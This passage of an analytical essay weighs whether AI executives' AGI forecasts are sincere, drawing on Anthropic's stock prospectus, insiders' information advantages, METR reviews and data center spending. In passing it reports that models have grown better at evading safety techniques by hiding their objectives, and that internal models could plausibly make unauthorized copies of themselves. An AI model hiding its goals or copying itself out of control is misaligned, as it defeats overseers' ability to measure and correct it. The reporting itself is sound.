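Frightening people probably does help sell AI, but that is a less convincing explanation of why executives do it. If it were simply a good way to sell AI, Nvidia and Microsoft should do it too, since both profit when customers think AI is powerful. But Huang attacks people who do it, and Satya Nadella prefers to talk about economic growth. Unlike ordinary advertising, warnings also invite regulation and give plaintiffs something to quote if a product causes harm. They can also attract criticism that marketers would normally avoid. Amodei complains that Anthropic's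 work on risk has brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

The advertising theory also doesn't explain why Amodei gave a short deadline. A company that wanted to sound powerful could warn of dangers without giving a date. His warning about a takeover of the internet expires in September 2027, and he will face ridicule if AI is clearly nowhere near capable of one by then.

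### The prospectus

A stock filing is a good place to test the theory because its readers are deciding whether to invest in the company. Anthropic published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26. American law lets buyers of newly listed shares sue over a materially false or misleading filing without proving that the company meant to deceive them. It also protects many companies' forecasts from lawsuits, but not those made in initial public offerings, so a company going public has good reason to leave out a date for powerful AI.

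| Subject | Amodei in essays and interviews | Anthropic in the prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to humanity | a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity | AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
| AI acting on its own | might be able to take over the internet in 6 to 12 months | might "take harmful actions independently and at scale" |
| Possible damage | hundreds of billions of dollars | possibly more than the whole insurance industry can cover |
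| Pace of progress | companies must slow down | progress could outrun the company's ability to evaluate and safeguard new models |
| AI that improves itself | to be pursued "very carefully, if at all" | the core of the business plan, in Mowshowitz's reading |

Anthropic's risk section is unusually long. Ortutay counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. Mills reports that the section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta. Length proves little by itself, since the quantum computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words with no comparable extinction risk to disclose. The content of Anthropic's section is more unusual than its length. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges that people "within our organization" share the concern about existential risk. The company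 also tells investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure how well aligned they are may decline.

Anthropic's prospectus is milder than Amodei's public statements. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as ordinary business issues, and plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

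Legal caution probably doesn't explain why the warnings are milder, because a company gets in more trouble for leaving out a risk than for overstating one. That is why lawyers list everything from data center protests to the loss of key staff. More likely, Anthropic doesn't think talk of extinction helps sell shares, which counts against the idea that Amodei's warnings are a sales pitch, at least to investors. The warnings it did include are also weak evidence of what its leaders expect, because a careful lawyer would write that something "could" happen even if the chance were only 2%.

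The two accounts mostly agree on the speed of progress, since Anthropic also warns investors that AI could soon speed up its research dramatically. They disagree about what the company should do next. In his essay, Amodei left open whether anyone should pursue self-improving AI. In the prospectus, by Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic says that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve self-improving AI, and that it won't slow down unilaterally. Investors are paying for that plan, so the prospectus is the better guide to what Anthropic intends to do.

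## What people inside the labs know that outsiders do not

Executives with strong incentives to exaggerate can still be right, because they see evidence that outsiders don't, as the employees who signed the 2024 open letter pointed out. Some of the labs' old secrets have since become public, so outsiders can now estimate how far ahead insiders were and how much that should have changed AGI forecasts.

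### What the labs keep private

When METR studied Anthropic's research between August and October 2026, Anthropic gave it much of the information a forecaster would want. METR's list, quoted by Mowshowitz, includes data on training and compute, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI was speeding up research, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff. Lorica (2026) pointed out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR still did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

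Insiders' most obvious private knowledge is about unreleased models. Labs use major models internally for months before releasing them, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*. Employees who work with one every day learn what it can do and where it still fails, which helps more in forecasting next year than in forecasting 2035. Staff can also run a model on a scale that customers can't afford. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimated that they can use something like 10,000 times as much compute.

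Companies also know roughly how good their next model will be before they pay to train it. A model's loss is a measure of how badly it predicts text, and it falls with training compute $C$ along a smooth curve,

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

where $b$ is negative and $c$ is the loss that no amount of compute can remove. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI described fitting this curve to models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss.

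Labs rarely share data of this kind. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss trend in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on December 4, a month after Jakub Pachocki published OpenAI's. A loss trend can show whether the next tenfold increase in compute is likely to bring a worthwhile improvement, but, like Altman's argument from scaling, it can't give a date for AGI. It also doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve science problems.

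Unpublished research ideas can give insiders reason to expect AGI earlier or later than outsiders do. In the Redwood Research post *How useful is the information you get*, Buck Shlegeris says that people at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the "Chinchilla" scaling laws before DeepMind published them in 2022. These laws showed that developers had been making their models too large for the amount of training data and could train better ones with the same compute. Shlegeris also thinks OpenAI's staff learned well before outsiders that reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps wouldn't be enough for massive gains. Knowing this was a reason to expect AGI later than the public did.

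Measurements of how much AI speeds up a company's own researchers matter most for AGI dates, since a large enough speedup would bring every later milestone forward. In August 2026, Anthropic publicly reported that AI had greatly sped up its research, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the company was less sure in the private version of the report. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

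A factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which a reader of the public report would not have guessed.

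Labs also keep their chip delivery dates secret. These dates determine when the next big training run can start, and so the earliest date for any model that needs it. If the chips come nine months late, that model will probably be late too, but the dates don't show whether it will be AGI.

### How far ahead insiders have been

| Case | Known inside the company | Known or available outside | Lead |
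|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | trained by August 2022 | released March 2023 | about 7 months |
| o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model | early version by November 2023 | released September 2024 | 10 months |
| OpenAI's mathematics olympiad model | July 2025 | result announced within days; comparable open model in November 2025 | days to know of it, 4 months to use an equivalent |
| Claude Mythos Preview | in use from February 24, 2026 | test results about a month later; still unreleased after four months | 1 month to know, more than 4 to use |
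| OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture | October 18, 2026 | October 26, 2026 | 8 days |
| Weaknesses in cryptography | undisclosed | announced December 5, 2026, without the methods | unknown |

Forecasters mainly need to know what a model can do, and they can often find out long before they can use it. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it would not release a model that good at mathematics for months. Noam Brown, who worked on the model, said the result surprised even many OpenAI researchers, so outsiders learned of it almost as soon as most of the company did. DeepSeek released an open model with a gold-medal score that November.

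*Beware delaying public deployment*, a summer 2026 post, gives the February date for Mythos. Anthropic published the model's test results long before most people could try it, so insiders' head start in knowing what it could do was much shorter than their head start in using it.

OpenAI's staff knew about the smoothing proof for eight days before it was published, according to the company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), but they had presumably known for longer how good the model was at mathematics. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) disclosed less. Each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They told the American government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods, so outsiders know that the models can do something new but can't judge how hard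 it was. Since both companies found weaknesses, neither seems to be far ahead of the other in this field.

In the spring of 2026, Shlegeris estimated that the inside access from a job at a frontier developer would be as useful to him as seeing two and a half months into the future. The company staff he asked gave a similar median. He is unusually well connected and often hears industry gossip, so an ordinary reader is further behind. His estimate also covered all the information that might help make AI safer, not just evidence about when AGI will arrive.

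Shlegeris thought competition would shorten insiders' lead in the near term, because companies could no longer hold back their best models for seven months. This fits Sam Altman's remark in the autumn of 2025 that OpenAI had nothing complete in-house that was significantly better than its products. But companies now also delay releases for safety reasons, and the US government has restricted some releases, including that of GPT-5.6. Shlegeris expected the lead to grow again if one company pulled clearly ahead, since it would have less reason to release its best models at all.

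### What a head start is worth

Suppose outsiders extend the trend in public models and expect AGI in $T$ years. An insider who sees a model $h$ years ahead of the public ones should expect it in $T-h$ years if progress continues at the same rate. Seeing a model six months early therefore moves the forecast by six months. If the insider also discovers that progress is now $k$ times as fast, the wait becomes

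$$\frac{T-h}{k}$$

| Outsiders' forecast | With a six-month head start | With the head start and doubled progress |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years |
| 10 years | 9.5 years | 4.75 years |
| 20 years | 19.5 years | 9.75 years |

Insiders' six-month head start in seeing new models shortens a timeline by six months however far away AGI is, while doubling the rate of progress shortens it by more the further away AGI seemed. Outsiders who know that companies hold models back can also subtract the six months themselves.

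So a head start can't explain the largest disagreements about AGI. Ege Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, at least 11 years later than the median Dario Amodei implied for powerful AI in February 2026. Full automation may be harder to achieve than powerful AI, but a ten-month head start, the longest in the list of cases, would still account for less than a tenth of the difference. If Amodei's date is based on secret information, that information must be about the rate of progress.

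### What a change in the rate looks like

Most secret improvements give a lab only a one-time head start. A trick that makes training three times as efficient lowers $a$ in the loss equation once but does not change the exponent $b$. If effective compute grows about tenfold a year, as Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated, a threefold gain puts a lab ahead by $\log_{10} 3 \approx 0.48$ years, or just under six months. After that, progress continues at the old rate. To change the rate, researchers would have to find a method that gains more from every extra unit of compute, a new kind of training that keeps improving models as they spend more on it, or a way for AI to keep speeding up their work.

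Reasoning models sped up AI progress. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. Suppose AGI was 60 points away in November 2023, when OpenAI already had an early version of o1. It would have been ten years away at 6 points a year, but a little over four at 14. An OpenAI researcher who knew about o1 could have been justified in shortening a forecast by nearly six years. But the researcher would have had to guess that the gains would continue, since the early results could just as easily have been a single jump.

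The best recent candidate for something only insiders knew is the twofold acceleration that METR found at Anthropic. In public models, it looks like a single jump at Mythos. Cotra called the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that METR's estimate of the pace of progress fell to 1.4 times the old rate when METR included other developers' models. METR suggested two possible reasons: Anthropic's older scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Even someone with Anthropic's internal data therefore can't be sure how much progress has sped up. With a six-month head start, a ten-year wait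 would shrink to about 6.8 years at 1.4 times the old rate, compared with 4.75 years at twice the old rate.

A cautious forecaster would update less than the formula suggests. In a 2025 post for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt wrote that if progress kept up with his compressed schedule for Anthropic through June 2026, he would raise his chance of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to perhaps 15%. His median would then be the start of 2031. He thought the last steps might be slow even if the earlier ones had been fast.

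### Whether the evidence is decisive

METR's visit to Anthropic is the closest thing to a test of whether insiders have seen something conclusive. According to Mowshowitz, the METR team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. After 11 weeks with the data, most of the team concluded that progress had about doubled. So the private evidence was strong enough to change the minds of informed skeptics.

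Even so, METR reported that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were still significantly uncertain about how to interpret what they had seen. Because of Anthropic's redactions, everyone else can see the conclusion but little of the evidence.

METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* makes it unlikely that any of the main labs had a secret AGI in March 2026. For the report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR concluded that these models could plausibly set up small unauthorized copies of themselves but couldn't make the copies highly robust against efforts to shut them down. A system as capable as the "powerful AI" Amodei describes would probably have done better. A company could still have hidden a model, because the companies chose what to share and could leave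 the project without METR disclosing it.

Disagreement among insiders also suggests that the labs have no decisive evidence, but less strongly than it seems to, because companies don't show every employee everything. Shlegeris guesses that a technical employee learns more than half of what the chief executive knows and a well-connected outsider doesn't. An engineer who expects AGI in 2040 may not have seen the best results. But OpenAI's leaders presumably have access to all the results, and they still disagree about whether the company has already built AGI.

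Labs also struggle to keep an advantage once they release a model. Since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a wider gap of six to seven months in hacking and computer security. Even if a released model depended on a decisive secret, rivals would probably match it within a year, partly by training on its answers, which copies what the model can do without revealing how its developer did it. Rivals can't train on the answers of an unreleased model, so fast copying is weak evidence of what the labs have now.

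Outsiders can sometimes detect a change in the rate of progress from public data. In early 2026 *METR Time Horizons* used METR's data to calculate that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. METR reported a doubling time of 3.6 months in November, which also works out to tenfold a year. The post forecast that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, and that hasn't happened so far, but its readers knew the pace as well as most insiders did.

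Both groups underestimated AI progress in mathematics. The proofs of 2026 show that an unreleased model can be much better than outsiders expect, which is the strongest reason to take insiders' hints seriously. But OpenAI had forecast "very small discoveries" for that year, which suggests that its own staff didn't expect the proofs either.

Mowshowitz thinks insiders had already stated their conclusions clearly in public while outsiders looked for a hidden message. People at the labs had been saying loudly that their private information pointed to short timelines. Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report. In his view, skeptics mostly lacked a reason to trust the insiders' conclusions.

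### When insiders share an outlook

One reason for distrust is that people at a lab can all be wrong in the same way. Those who expect AGI soon are more likely to take the job, and afterwards they use the same models and talk mostly to one another. If the errors in $n$ people's forecasts have an average correlation of $\rho$, their average is only as reliable as that of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

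independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred employees are worth about two. Nobody has measured the real correlation, but it is unlikely to be small.

Insiders' estimates of their own productivity are especially prone to this problem. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. In a 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but people may not have become better at judging their own speed.

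Counting what people produce avoids the guesswork but can also mislead. In July, METR (2026) tried to infer how much faster Anthropic's researchers were working from the rise in the code they merged, and one version of the calculation gave a speedup of 2.3 to 2.7 times. METR warned that, besides the usual problems with counting code, researchers might be producing code that doesn't help their research because making it with AI is fun.

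Insiders who share an outlook can also miss what competitors are doing. According to Shlegeris, DeepSeek's V3 model was much better than most people, including employees of American AI companies, had expected. ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised even the people who built it, though they had been using the technology for months.

A company could test how much its staff know by asking them and a group of outside forecasters to predict the next model's scores before training begins, then publishing both sets of predictions when the model comes out. No frontier developer appears to have published such a comparison.

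## Data center spending as evidence of belief

A lab with private evidence that AGI would arrive within a year or two would have good reason to order more computing power before telling anyone why. Its orders might then be better evidence of its beliefs than its forecasts, because ordering data centers it doesn't need can cost hundreds of billions of dollars, a much greater loss than an executive's embarrassment over a wrong forecast.

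### What a purchase can reveal

Economists have inferred what people want from what they buy since Paul Samuelson proposed the method, called revealed preference, in 1938. Revealed belief applies the same idea to what people expect. It is harder to read, because a purchase depends on both how likely a payoff seems and how large it would be. A company that cares only about its average profit will pay a cost $C$ for a chance $p$ of a payoff $V$ whenever

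$$p > \frac{C}{V}$$

Suppose a company spends $200 billion on data centers that would be worth $5 trillion if AGI arrived by 2030 and nothing otherwise. The purchase makes sense if the chance of AGI by then is above 4%. If the data centers would still be worth $150 billion for ordinary cloud business without AGI, the threshold falls to about 1%. So a company might make even a very large purchase while thinking AGI by 2030 is unlikely.

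### The sums

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on long-lived assets such as chips and data centers in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute, so what they have promised or plan to pay is a better measure for them.

| Company | Spending | Current revenue, per year | Spending per dollar of revenue |
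|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026 | about $500 billion | $0.40 |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion in 2026 | $282 billion (year to June 2025) | $0.60 at most |
| Meta | $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026 | about $258 billion | $0.54 |
| SpaceX, including xAI | about $70 billion in 2026 | about $58 billion | $1.20 |
| Anthropic | $630 billion to $750 billion over several years | about $46 billion | $14 to $16 |
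| OpenAI | about $856 billion from 2026 to 2030 | about $36 billion (expected for 2026) | $24 |

The revenue figures for Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic are their latest published quarterly figures multiplied by four. Google's is the annual rate its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave in October, as reported in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Microsoft's is more than a year old, so its true ratio is lower. The SpaceX figures come from *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) and cover rockets and satellites as well as AI, which brought in just over half of the quarter's revenue.

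OpenAI's $856 billion figure for compute comes from a presentation it prepared in July for a computing deal. In February, it had told investors the figure was about $600 billion. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, points out that the newer figure may include more kinds of infrastructure, so some of the increase may not be additional spending. Spread over five years, the $856 billion is about $4.80 a year for each dollar of revenue that OpenAI projected for 2026 in the same presentation.

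Counts of Anthropic's commitments differ too. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) adds up seven contracts in the company's October stock filing and gets $630 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) finds at least $475 billion in cloud contracts and as much as $750 billion with chip leases included. In September, before the filing, The Information had counted $517 billion (cited in Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

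These sums overlap. Anthropic has pledged at least $390 billion of its total to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, which are building data centers partly to fulfill those contracts. When Anthropic orders compute and Amazon builds it, both companies' spending figures reflect the same bet by Anthropic.

### "Off by only a year"

In February 2026, Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei why Anthropic wasn't buying all the compute it could get if a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" was only a year or two away. Amodei answered that he had to order compute before he knew how much he could sell. Data centers take a year or two to build or reserve, so early in 2026 he was choosing how much compute to have in 2027.

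Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year. Two more years at that pace would take it to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If Amodei ordered $1 trillion a year of compute to match, but revenue grew only fivefold a year, the company would go bankrupt. It would also go bankrupt if the boom came late, and Amodei said that being off by "only a year" would be enough to destroy it.

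Later in the interview, Amodei described a simplified company whose numbers can be used to work through this. The company spends $100 billion a year on compute, half for research and half to serve customers, and takes in $150 billion. At that ratio, serving $1 trillion of demand takes about $667 billion of compute. The table gives the first year's profit or loss for three sizes of order, counting only the cost of compute.

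| Demand at the end of 2027 | Order $667 billion | Order $300 billion | Order $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion (tenfold growth) | +$333 billion | +$150 billion | +$50 billion |
| $250 billion (fivefold growth) | −$417 billion | −$50 billion | +$50 billion |
| $100 billion (tenfold growth, a year late) | −$567 billion | −$200 billion | $0 |

Each extra dollar of compute earns 50 cents if customers want it and loses a dollar if they don't. Ordering it pays on average only if

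$$0.5\,p > 1-p, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

where $p$ is the chance that demand will be there in time. Amodei told Patel that the one-to-three-year estimate was roughly a 50/50 hunch, and he expected large revenues to take another year or two after that. His chance of $1 trillion in demand by the end of 2027 must therefore have been well under two-thirds. A cautious order is what his stated beliefs recommend, so Anthropic's caution doesn't show that he was exaggerating. It does fit badly with the company's official line that it "expects" powerful AI by early 2027, unless it also expected customers to be slow.

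Someone who expects powerful AI in 2036 would also order cautiously. Patel told Amodei that his plans were compatible with the view that trillions of dollars in value were ten years away. Amodei replied that he didn't hold this view. That may well be true, but his purchases in early 2026 weren't enough to confirm it.

Amodei's argument also depends on whether Anthropic can borrow enough. Suppose the contracts last five years and the boom comes one year late. A company that ordered $667 billion a year loses $567 billion in the first year and then makes $333 billion in each of the next four, for a total profit of about $770 billion. A company that ordered $100 billion a year makes $200 billion in total. The larger order is more profitable, provided the company survives the first year. Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Tully, and expected about $100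 billion more from its stock listing, so lenders would have to cover roughly $345 billion. Lenders who were sure the boom was only a year late would be willing to do so. If Amodei couldn't count on them, Anthropic's caution is partly evidence about what lenders believe.

Patel also objected that a company with millions of geniuses wouldn't need to wait for customers, because it could set them to work on AI research or have them start companies of their own. Amodei doubted that $1 trillion a year of compute would be much more useful than $300 billion. If intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources, as Sam Altman has written, the extra $700 billion adds about half as much intelligence as a tenfold increase in spending would. Patel answered that this gain matters a great deal if a competitor gets it. Amodei conceded there would be some gain but thought the competitor might go bankrupt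 first.

### What Anthropic did next

Events since the interview suggest that Anthropic had ordered too little computing power. Tenfold annual growth from $10 billion at the start of January would have brought its annualized revenue to about $24 billion by the middle of the second quarter, but the actual figure for that quarter was $46 billion. Anthropic would also have had no reason to rent more computing power if it had capacity to spare. Yet in May it agreed to rent some from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, with the capacity arriving in May and June, according to SpaceX's stock filing, quoted by Willison (2026).

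Amodei had also told Patel that AI companies make a profit when they underestimate demand and a loss when they overestimate it. Anthropic had told investors to expect profits starting in 2028. Tully reports that Anthropic made an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion in the first half of 2026, which excludes stock pay and a large paper loss on convertible notes.

Anthropic's commitments to suppliers then grew to many times its revenue. Because the sales came first, the simplest explanation is that Anthropic was catching up with customer demand, though its commitments now go well beyond that. It can't cancel about 70% of the contracts by value, or $441 billion. Most of its customers pay only for what they use, and as of June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion in future purchases, according to Kahn. Anthropic's noncancelable commitments were about 41 times as large.

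Amodei has made something closer to the bet he warned about. If revenue stayed at $46 billion a year, paying the fixed commitments alone would take more than nine years of it. This is better evidence of confidence than anything he told Patel, but he may only be confident that revenue will grow. Anthropic needs revenue to rise several times over, and AI much better than today's could produce that growth without being a "country of geniuses."

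Amodei also defended the industry's overall spending. He estimated that companies were building 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026, that this was roughly tripling every year, and that each gigawatt cost $10 billion to $15 billion a year. At that rate, capacity would reach 300 gigawatts by 2029, at $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. He said this was exactly what one would expect if his forecast were right.

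Spending by the largest buyers is not growing that fast. The four companies' combined spending rose 84% in the year to the third quarter, and they expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely in 2027, an increase of less than 40%. Other buyers' spending is growing faster, and analysts expect SpaceX's to nearly triple by 2028, but from a base a tenth of the size. Unless a gigawatt becomes much cheaper, the industry is spending as if it expects strong growth, but less than Amodei projects for 2029.

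### Forecasts that look too small

OpenAI also told investors in a July presentation that it expected its revenue to grow from roughly $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, according to Stan. That is growth of about 77% a year for four years, which almost no company of OpenAI's size has managed. Its revenue in 2030 would still be lower than Google's is now.

OpenAI's leaders have made forecasts that sound much bigger than its projected revenue. Altman expected OpenAI to declare AGI internally by the end of 2026 and has said that early superintelligence could arrive by the end of 2028. Patel put the world's wages at about $50 trillion a year. It is unclear why OpenAI would earn only 0.7% of that, or about $350 billion, four years after building a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

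Amodei replied that people take time to adopt new inventions. He gave Patel the example of the polio vaccine, which has existed for decades without reaching everyone who needs it. He expected AI to spread much faster, with trillions of dollars in revenue arriving one or two years after powerful AI. He thought the delay could be as long as five years but was skeptical that it would be.

A five-year delay would reconcile OpenAI's forecast with AGI at the end of 2026. A two-year delay would not, since the trillions would then start in 2029. Recent experience also favors the shorter delay, because businesses adopt AI quickly when it does something they want. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier. Pointing to a delay also does not defend Mustafa Suleyman's August 2027 forecast, which was about adoption itself.

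OpenAI's forecast is easier to defend if AI is much cheaper than human labor. If OpenAI has a third of the market in 2030, its forecast implies that the whole industry will take in about $1 trillion. If AI also costs a tenth as much as the labor it replaces, the industry would be doing work that used to cost $10 trillion, or about a fifth of the world's wages. That would be one of the largest economic changes in history, and most of the benefit would go to customers. Altman has long argued that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, so OpenAI has reason to expect something like this.

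OpenAI had a reason to make its forecast as high as it could defend, because it was negotiating for computing power and its supplier would have wanted proof that it could pay. The modest figure is therefore less likely to be a deliberately low number for investors, and is stronger evidence of what the company expected.

The same document shows how much OpenAI is relying on growth. If its revenue grew by a steady 77% a year, it would total about $760 billion from 2026 to 2030, about $100 billion less than the company plans to spend on compute and infrastructure. OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more cash than it brought in over those years.

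Anthropic says in its filing, "We expect our revenue growth rate to decline over time." This means very little, though critics could quote it against the company. Growth would have to slow even if Amodei were right about everything, because another two years of fourteenfold growth would bring Anthropic's revenue to more than $3 trillion for the first half of 2028 alone.

The company's share price is better evidence of what investors expect. PitchBook (2026), a financial data firm, calculated that a valuation of $965 billion required Anthropic to have $345 billion to $450 billion in revenue in 2030. Adding OpenAI's forecast brings the total for the two leading labs to between $695 billion and $800 billion. Amodei found it hard to imagine that AI would not be earning trillions before 2030. By October, bankers anticipated a valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion, which would roughly double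 the revenue Anthropic needs if the margins PitchBook assumed stay the same. Investors were moving towards Amodei's view, although even the higher valuation doesn't depend on AI becoming a "country of geniuses".

### Other reasons to spend

The amounts these companies spend don't match how much they talk about superintelligence. Amazon plans to spend the most in 2026, about $220 billion. By Fitzgerald's count, nobody mentioned superintelligence on its October earnings call. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, talked about customers and said that Amazon's cloud division could have $1 trillion in annual revenue in five to ten years. Nobody mentioned superintelligence on Google's call either. Meta, which is spending much less than both, began its results with a quotation from Mark Zuckerberg about "delivering personal superintelligence for everyone" (Meta, 2026).

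Paying customers explain much of the cloud companies' spending. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year, and Microsoft's Azure cloud grew 48%. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company still had "demand that exceeds supply". Google says its servers generally last six years, so those it installs now will be in use until about 2032. These servers could pay for themselves whether AGI arrives in 2027, in 2031 or not at all.

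Current customer demand doesn't explain all of the spending on data centers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its models to customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for developing future ones. A company that cared only about today's demand would not spend four times as much on developing future models. But competition could also explain the ratio, since a lab that stopped improving its models would soon lose customers to rivals.

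Fear of falling behind can keep companies spending on data centers even if none of them expects AGI soon. Google also has its search business to protect. Growth in search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 12% in the third, and investors worry that AI is taking business from it. Google would therefore have reason to build even if AI did no more than replace web search.

It also matters whose money is at risk. Partners are financing much of OpenAI's compute, which allowed its planned spending to rise while its expected cash burn fell. Shareholders of the four largest spenders are giving up cash that the companies could have paid out to them. Those companies had $62 billion left after capital spending over the past 12 months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Executives own shares too, and Zuckerberg's fortune is mostly Meta stock, but chief executives will usually stay rich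 even if they overbuild with shareholders' money, and they would be remembered for missing AGI if they built too little.

Some commitments are also smaller than they look. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX is worth nearly $45 billion if it runs until May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is firmly committed to only about $3.75 billion at any moment. The 70% of its contracts that Anthropic can't cancel are much better evidence of what it believes than the announced total.

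The SpaceX deal is better evidence of what Elon Musk believes. He is renting out capacity at Colossus and Colossus II, and SpaceX was training Grok 5, the model he says will be AGI, at Colossus II. Someone convinced that his own lab was about to reach AGI would normally keep every chip for it instead of renting them to a stronger rival. Musk may have needed the money, and the 90-day clause lets him take the chips back, but for now he has chosen to rent them out.

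### What would tell the explanations apart

A fall in demand would be the clearest test. If customers cut back, a company that was only serving demand would cancel what it could, while one that kept building would have to be expecting something its customers hadn't yet seen. Demand hasn't fallen yet, but investors have started to apply pressure. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after its October results, wiping out $500 billion in market value. The company had just said that its spending would "increase significantly" in 2027. If it lowers that plan in early 2027 while its cloud business is still growing quickly, then its spending was limited by shareholders' patience rather than by a belief about AGI.

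The timing of orders would help distinguish a belief in near-term AGI from general optimism about AI. A lab that expects automated researchers in 2028 should pay a large premium for compute in 2027 and 2028 and care much less about a discount for 2031. Most published totals cover several years, so outsiders can't see the timing. OpenAI could show it by breaking down its $856 billion total by year.

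If fear of rivals drives the spending instead, companies should match one another's cuts. If Microsoft cut its spending sharply and Google and Amazon soon followed, competition was probably influencing them more than expectations of AGI. Microsoft did lower its spending plan for 2026 by $5 billion in October, but only because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, and the others didn't follow.

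Executives' personal trades would be evidence of their beliefs that isn't open to the objection that they are betting other people's money. Musk agreed before SpaceX's listing in June not to sell any of his shares until 2027. If he then sold a large stake just before the date he gives for superhuman AI, that would suggest he didn't believe the date, though he might simply need the cash for something else.

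## How governments have used the claims

Governments, like AI companies, have to commit money years before they know how good AI will be. Some officials have used executives' forecasts to help make these decisions, and the clearest documented case comes from Brussels. Decisions in Washington are harder to tie to a forecast. In 2026, officials in both places have reacted more to what AI models have already done than to forecasts.

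### "Already next year"

On May 20, 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission (the EU's executive), spoke at a conference about the EU budget. She said that during the last budget negotiations, officials had thought AI would "only approach human reasoning around 2050", but "now we expect this to happen already next year".

In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025), von der Leyen was arguing for a more flexible budget. The EU allocates 90% of its spending at the start of each seven-year budget, and officials had designed the current one in 2019 and 2020. She added that nobody could know where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget. Her argument required only that the timing be uncertain, so it would have worked just as well if she had said that experts' dates ranged from 2026 to 2050.

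Three months earlier, in her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* in Paris, she had said more cautiously that "some expect" models close to human reasoning within a year. In May she said "we" instead of "some".

Her two dates also seem to be different kinds of forecast. The 2050 date resembles a median from a survey of AI researchers, such as the 2047 that Katja Grace and colleagues found in 2023 for machines outperforming humans at every task. The 2026 date matches the earliest that Dario Amodei had given for powerful AI. Comparing a survey median with one person's earliest date makes expectations appear to have moved further than they had.

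### The documents request and the letter

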